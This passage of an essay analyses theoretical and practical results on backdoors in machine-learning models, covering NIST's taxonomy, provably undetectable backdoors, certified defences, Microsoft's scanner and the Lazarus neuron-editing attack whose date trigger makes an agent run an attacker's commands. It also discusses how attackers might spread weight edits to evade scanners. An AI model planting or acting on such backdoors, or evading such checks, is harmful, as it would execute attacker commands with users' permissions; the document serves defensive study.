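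The bibliography has about 450 entries but none of the 2019 papers by Degwekar, Gourdeau, Garg, Etesami and their colleagues on when robust learning is infeasible and whether limited computing power holds an attacker back. They are probably missing because they give a security officer nothing to act on. Their hard tasks are artificial, whereas a limit on detection matters to anyone thinking of buying a detector.

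NIST (2024) said that Tramèr's theorem, which equates detection with robust classification, ignores computing time and allows a factor of two in the size of the changes. The 2025 edition calls the two equivalent but mentions neither condition. The first condition matters because a task with no fast robust classifier may still have a fast detector.

### "Information-theoretically undetectable"

Both editions describe the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically undetectable", meaning that no test could find them, however long it ran. The 2022 paper mostly proves the weaker claim that no efficient test can find them if certain problems are hard. The label comes closest to fitting the simplest construction, which uses a secret pattern of even and odd sums, but even there it holds only for testers who can't see the code and can submit only a limited number of inputs.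 In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published the first white-box backdoor in this literature that is close to undetectable by tests with no time limit.

A related problem in the taxonomy's introduction is that Vassilev and colleagues hold machine learning to a standard that the encryption protecting a bank transfer would fail. They write that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with information-theoretic security, and they contrast this with machine learning, which has no such proofs. Most cryptography in daily use relies on computational assumptions instead.

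The wording matters in practice. If a backdoor were undetectable in the information-theoretic sense, no advance in algorithms could help a customer find it, but a fast enough algorithm for lattice problems would help a customer find the Fourier-feature backdoor. NIST's record of the 2025 edition lists a correction from April 2025 and an error reported that June, and neither concerns this wording.

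Both editions qualify the attack's consequences with "If proven practical". The 2024 edition says that organisations might then have to rely on controlling access to a model and thoroughly vetting third-party components. The 2025 edition no longer mentions vetting and says that such attacks would make it more important to prevent insider threats. Dropping vetting was reasonable, since inspecting a component can't reveal an undetectable backdoor. But neither passage mentions the remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed, a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with properly drawn random numbers. In another chapter, the 2025 edition does list the random number generator among the parts of a training program that an attacker might modify.

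Vassilev and colleagues also recommend using cryptography to attest to the origin and integrity of data and models. They credit this advice to the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, published in 2021, a year before the backdoor theorem, so the theorem can't have been its source. Their passage on supply chains cites the theorem after an experimental finding that poisoned models can keep their hidden behaviour through safety training, as support for a concern that practitioners already had.

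### Proofs that come with a procedure

The taxonomy also covers certified defences, a kind of theory that engineers can use directly. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, protects against corrupted training data by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one classifier on each, and taking a majority vote.

Suppose the training data is split into 1,000 parts, with one classifier trained on each, and for some input 600 classifiers answer "cat" and 400 answer "dog". If the method assigns each example to a part without looking at the others, a corrupted example can affect only one classifier. The attacker has to change 100 votes to force a tie, so 99 corrupted examples can't change the answer. The user can calculate this guarantee from the vote count for each input. The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a thousandth of the data.

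Randomized smoothing has a similar history. It began as a way to certify image classifiers, and Vassilev and colleagues record that it motivated SmoothLLM, a defence for language models that runs many randomly altered copies of a prompt through the model and combines the answers. The influence is documented, though SmoothLLM mainly borrowed a technique. Vassilev and colleagues also say that certified methods against poisoning need more research before they can handle more complex models, and that applying them to very large models is a further challenge.

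Another theoretical result in the taxonomy resembles the 2022 theorem but doesn't involve cryptography. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that, without further assumptions, a backdoor planted through the training data is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If every training picture with a yellow sticker has the label "truck", nobody can tell from the data alone, however much computing power they have, whether someone planted the stickers or the trucks really had them. Khaddaj and colleagues then assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and used this assumption to find and remove the poisoned examples. An attacker might try to evade such methods with a backdoor like Eggen and colleagues', which strengthens a feature the network already uses.

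### Testing language models

The 2024 edition gives a theorem as its reason for one recommendation. It says that theoretical limits on censoring language models require other ways of managing risk, such as controlled gateways to the model. The theorem, by Glukhov and colleagues, concerns detectors meant to stop every forbidden output.

The 2025 edition adds a second theorem. If a model has any probability of showing some behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing before release useful, because it can close many routes and make attacks require more resources than most attackers will commit. But they say organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing for models with potentially harmful capabilities or in high-stakes uses.

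Goldwasser, Kreuter and colleagues added in 2025 that a filter cannot in general catch every harmful prompt if it has much less computing power than the model it guards. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), omits that condition.

Public statements about the taxonomy were looser. When NIST announced the 2024 edition, it said that developers have no foolproof defence. SecurityWeek quoted Vassilev as saying that securing AI algorithms involves theoretical problems nobody has solved, and that anyone who claims otherwise is selling "snake oil". Calling a problem unsolved is a weaker claim than an impossibility theorem, which rules out a solution under its assumptions. Vassilev's remark describes the state of the field after years of broken defences and does not depend on any proof about backdoors.

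### Microsoft's scanner and the Lazarus backdoor

Microsoft's work on backdoors in language models also started from experiments. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, introduces a scanner and cites work by the AI company Anthropic as motivation. Anthropic had trained models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft identified three practical signals that a model may be poisoned. The scanner is useful if real attackers leave such signals, and the theorems prove only that some attackers can avoid leaving them.

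In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described an attack called Lazarus, which needs no training. The attacker edits fewer than ten dormant neurons, units of the network that rarely activate, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The edited neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. If the model runs as an agent with terminal access, the agent executes the command with its own permissions. The trigger can be as ordinary as the date changing to 2027. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

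The edited model passes the usual evaluations. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that AI agents can find the edits when asked to look for unusual weights, and that one such agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, had discovered most of the threat on its own. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe, and that reliable detection requires comparing it with the original weights.

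This only partly resembles the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. For someone who can only run the model, Lazarus works like their simplest backdoor. If the trigger is ten words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible triggers, and no tester will guess the right one. This argument requires no cryptography. But if the trigger is a date, a tester who sets the clock forward will find the backdoor. Lazarus is detectable in practice by someone who can read the weights, since the agents found it.

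Their success is consistent with the theory, which holds only that some backdoors escape every efficient test. Lazarus doesn't confirm the theory either, because Papailiopoulos's statement would be true even if every problem in cryptography turned out to be easy. A scan that catches all known edits can still miss a new one. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam compared the situation to ordinary software, which people learned decades ago not to trust just because it behaves well in tests. On this evidence, Lazarus and the theory support the same warning for different reasons.

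They agree more on the remedy. The theorems of 2022 concern a customer who has only the finished model, and Eggen and colleagues had to assume that their customer can't train a clean network for comparison. Neither setting covers someone who has a trusted copy of the original. If the two files should be identical, that person can find every change by comparing them bit by bit, even if cryptography was used to hide it. Papailiopoulos therefore stresses provenance, a record of where a model came from and whether anyone changed it on the way.

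The comparison is less decisive after legitimate further training, which changes nearly all the weights. Microsoft advises looking at the pattern of the changes. Ordinary training spreads them broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. An attacker who knows this rule can try to spread the changes out. The backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, which hides its signal under random noise, was designed not to look like a few conspicuous edits.

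If the original trainer was dishonest, the first published version already contains the backdoor, so there is no clean copy to compare it with. The strongest theorems are about this case, which Microsoft's procedure doesn't cover.

Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's chief information security officer, objected to relying on AI agents as auditors because Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who deliberately works around them. The false-positive rate could easily decide whether the method is usable. Suppose a website receives a million models, 100 of them with backdoors, and an auditor catches 99% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 bad models and about 10,000 good ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. According to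 ITPro, Microsoft advises model-sharing sites to state clearly that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

### Doubts about the theorems

Practitioners have several reasons to treat the backdoor theorems as a distant concern, one of which is that the theorems are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the problem grows, whereas a company has a model of one particular size. Cryptographers deal with this by estimating how many operations the best known attack would take at a given key length, then choosing a length that makes the attack impractical. Collins and colleagues did not set such a target when they implemented the Fourier-feature backdoor, so the theorem gives no assurance at the sizes they used.

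The models are also simple. Quanta Magazine presented this simplicity as a trade-off for the 2022 paper's mathematical rigour. The four later papers on deep and pretrained networks come closer to practice, but none proves that a network trained in the ordinary way, with nothing added, can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

Building cryptography into a network is difficult because a cipher or signature check takes bits as input, while a network accepts any real numbers. Schneier's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* describes a paper showing that natural implementations of block ciphers in ReLU networks are insecure. An attacker who submits numbers other than 0 and 1 can break them in time that grows only linearly with the size of the problem.

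The signature backdoor contains no secret for such an attacker to extract, since the network holds only the public key. But an input with values between 0 and 1 might pass the signature check without a valid signature, and then anyone could use the backdoor. A network with threshold units that output only 0 or 1 can avoid this by first rounding every input number to a bit. ReLU units can't round perfectly because their output is continuous, so the proof for bits needs extra work before it covers a ReLU network. This gap should concern the attacker more than the customer.

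Quanta Magazine introduced the 2022 result with the example of a contractor who sells the secret key to the highest bidder. Microsoft's account of Lazarus suggests that companies that train their own models are also exposed, because an outsider can change the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. However, an intruder who edits a finished model usually leaves a clean earlier version somewhere. The attacker gets the full benefit of the theorems only by controlling the training, or at least its random numbers.

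Such an attacker may also not need lattice-based cryptography. Apruzzese and colleagues make a similar point in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", which the 2024 taxonomy cites. If a backdoor made by editing ten neurons passes the evaluations a company runs, a provably undetectable one offers the attacker little extra until the company starts checking weights. That may change as scanners improve, because attackers will have more reason to use backdoors that the scanners can't detect.

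### What each result assumes

The theorems also differ in how much they assume. The table groups the field's main results by the assumption each one requires.

| Assumption | Results that rest on it | Standing in late 2026 | What its failure would undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, or recognising squares modulo N, is hard | Kearns and Valiant on learning formulas; the trapdoor-generator task of Bubeck and colleagues | A large quantum computer would break it, but none exists yet | The evidence that these tasks are hard to learn |
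| One-way functions exist | The coded task of Degwekar and colleagues; the signature backdoor of 2022; in a stronger form, the signature task of Garg and colleagues | No known threat | All of these results, along with most of cryptography |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard | The task of Degwekar and colleagues that needs no added label | No efficient algorithm publicly known | The hardness of that task |
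| Lattice problems, including LWE, are hard | The Fourier-feature backdoor; the key holder's advantage in the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues | No efficient algorithm publicly known, even for quantum computers | The case that the first is undetectable; the second would stay hidden, but its key could lose its value |
| Sparse PCA is hard | The ReLU backdoor of 2022; the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues | An open conjecture with little use in deployed cryptography | The case that these backdoors are undetectable |
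| Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | The obfuscated backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues; the proof of Christiano and colleagues that no efficient defender works for all circuits | Believed possible, far too slow to use | Both proofs, leaving the questions open |
| Even approximate 3SAT takes exponential time | The lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues for halfspaces under ℓ∞ changes | An open conjecture | The claim that their algorithm is nearly the best possible |
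| None | The data bound of Schmidt and colleagues; the learners of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri; the attacks of Etesami and colleagues; Tramèr's reduction; the statistical query bound of Bubeck and colleagues; the statistical undetectability of Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor | Proved | Nothing |

A theorem without assumptions can still have a narrow scope, as the statistical query bound and the data bound of Schmidt and colleagues do, so the last row isn't necessarily the most useful one.

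Even where the assumptions hold, they don't all give equally strong security. The hardness of sparse PCA rests on that of the planted clique problem, which an algorithm can solve in time of order n^(log n) by searching all small groups of people. That is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, so the security margin is smaller than cryptographers usually want. Obfuscation needs several assumptions at once. In the best-founded construction, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, one of them concerns elliptic curves and would fail against a large quantum computer, although researchers have proposed other constructions that might survive.

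### Quantum computers

The assumption most visibly in danger is that factoring is hard. In 1994, Peter Shor found an efficient way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer (AI Frontiers, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*). According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, quantum computers are still too small and make too many errors to do this, but results from Google and the start-up Oratomic suggest that the threat to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography may arrive sooner than many scientists predicted.

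*Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, describes two advances from the spring of 2026. A group at Caltech found a way to keep a quantum computation going despite errors using fewer resources than before. Google found a way to run Shor's algorithm against 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer resources, but withheld the details and published only a zero-knowledge proof that its circuit exists.

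The security engineer Valsorda (2026) noted that two specialists, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, had set 2029 as their deadline for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, the earliest such deadline he knew of. He also quoted Aaronson's clearest public warning, a comparison with nuclear fission research, which stopped being published between 1939 and 1940. The comparison is not evidence that anyone has a secret result, but Google has withheld its circuit, so the public literature is no longer a complete record of what researchers can do.

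A quantum computer that factors large numbers would weaken the theory of robustness only modestly. Its owner could learn the trapdoor-generator task, but the task would remain hard for learners on ordinary computers unless someone also found a fast way to factor on those. The coded task of Degwekar and colleagues already supports the same point from a weaker assumption. Kearns and Valiant's method also works with any cryptosystem whose decryption is simple enough.

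A trainer who had planted a backdoor based on RSA signatures might lose more, because anyone with such a machine could compute the secret key from the public key in the model and use the backdoor too. The trainer can avoid this by choosing a signature scheme that doesn't depend on factoring.

### AI systems as code-breakers

AI may change how much confidence these assumptions deserve. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought that a powerful new public code-breaking capability could hardly come at a better time. The world is moving from RSA and elliptic curves to schemes based on newer problems, many of them about lattices, which people have had less time to attack. If AI systems try hard to solve these problems and fail, cryptographers will have better reasons to trust them.

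Green made two exceptions: AI systems might undermine all the hard problems together, or we might live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible.

The results in the table would divide fairly cleanly in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Factoring, LWE and the version of LPN that Degwekar and colleagues use would all have to be easy, because any one of them, if hard, gives public-key encryption. Obfuscation couldn't exist either, since together with one-way functions it would also give public-key encryption. The Fourier-feature backdoor and the obfuscated backdoors would therefore lose their proofs. But digital signatures need only one-way functions, so the black-box backdoor of 2022 and the coded task would survive, and a customer who can only query a finished model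 would be no better off.

If one-way functions also did not exist, the signature backdoor would no longer work either. By the win-win theorem, no task of the kind Degwekar and colleagues define could then have an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn.

A late break may be less useful here than it is against encryption. Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them once someone breaks the cipher, even twenty years later. A customer who stores a suspect model can also examine it once a better algorithm appears, but by then the bank may have approved the loans and retired the model.
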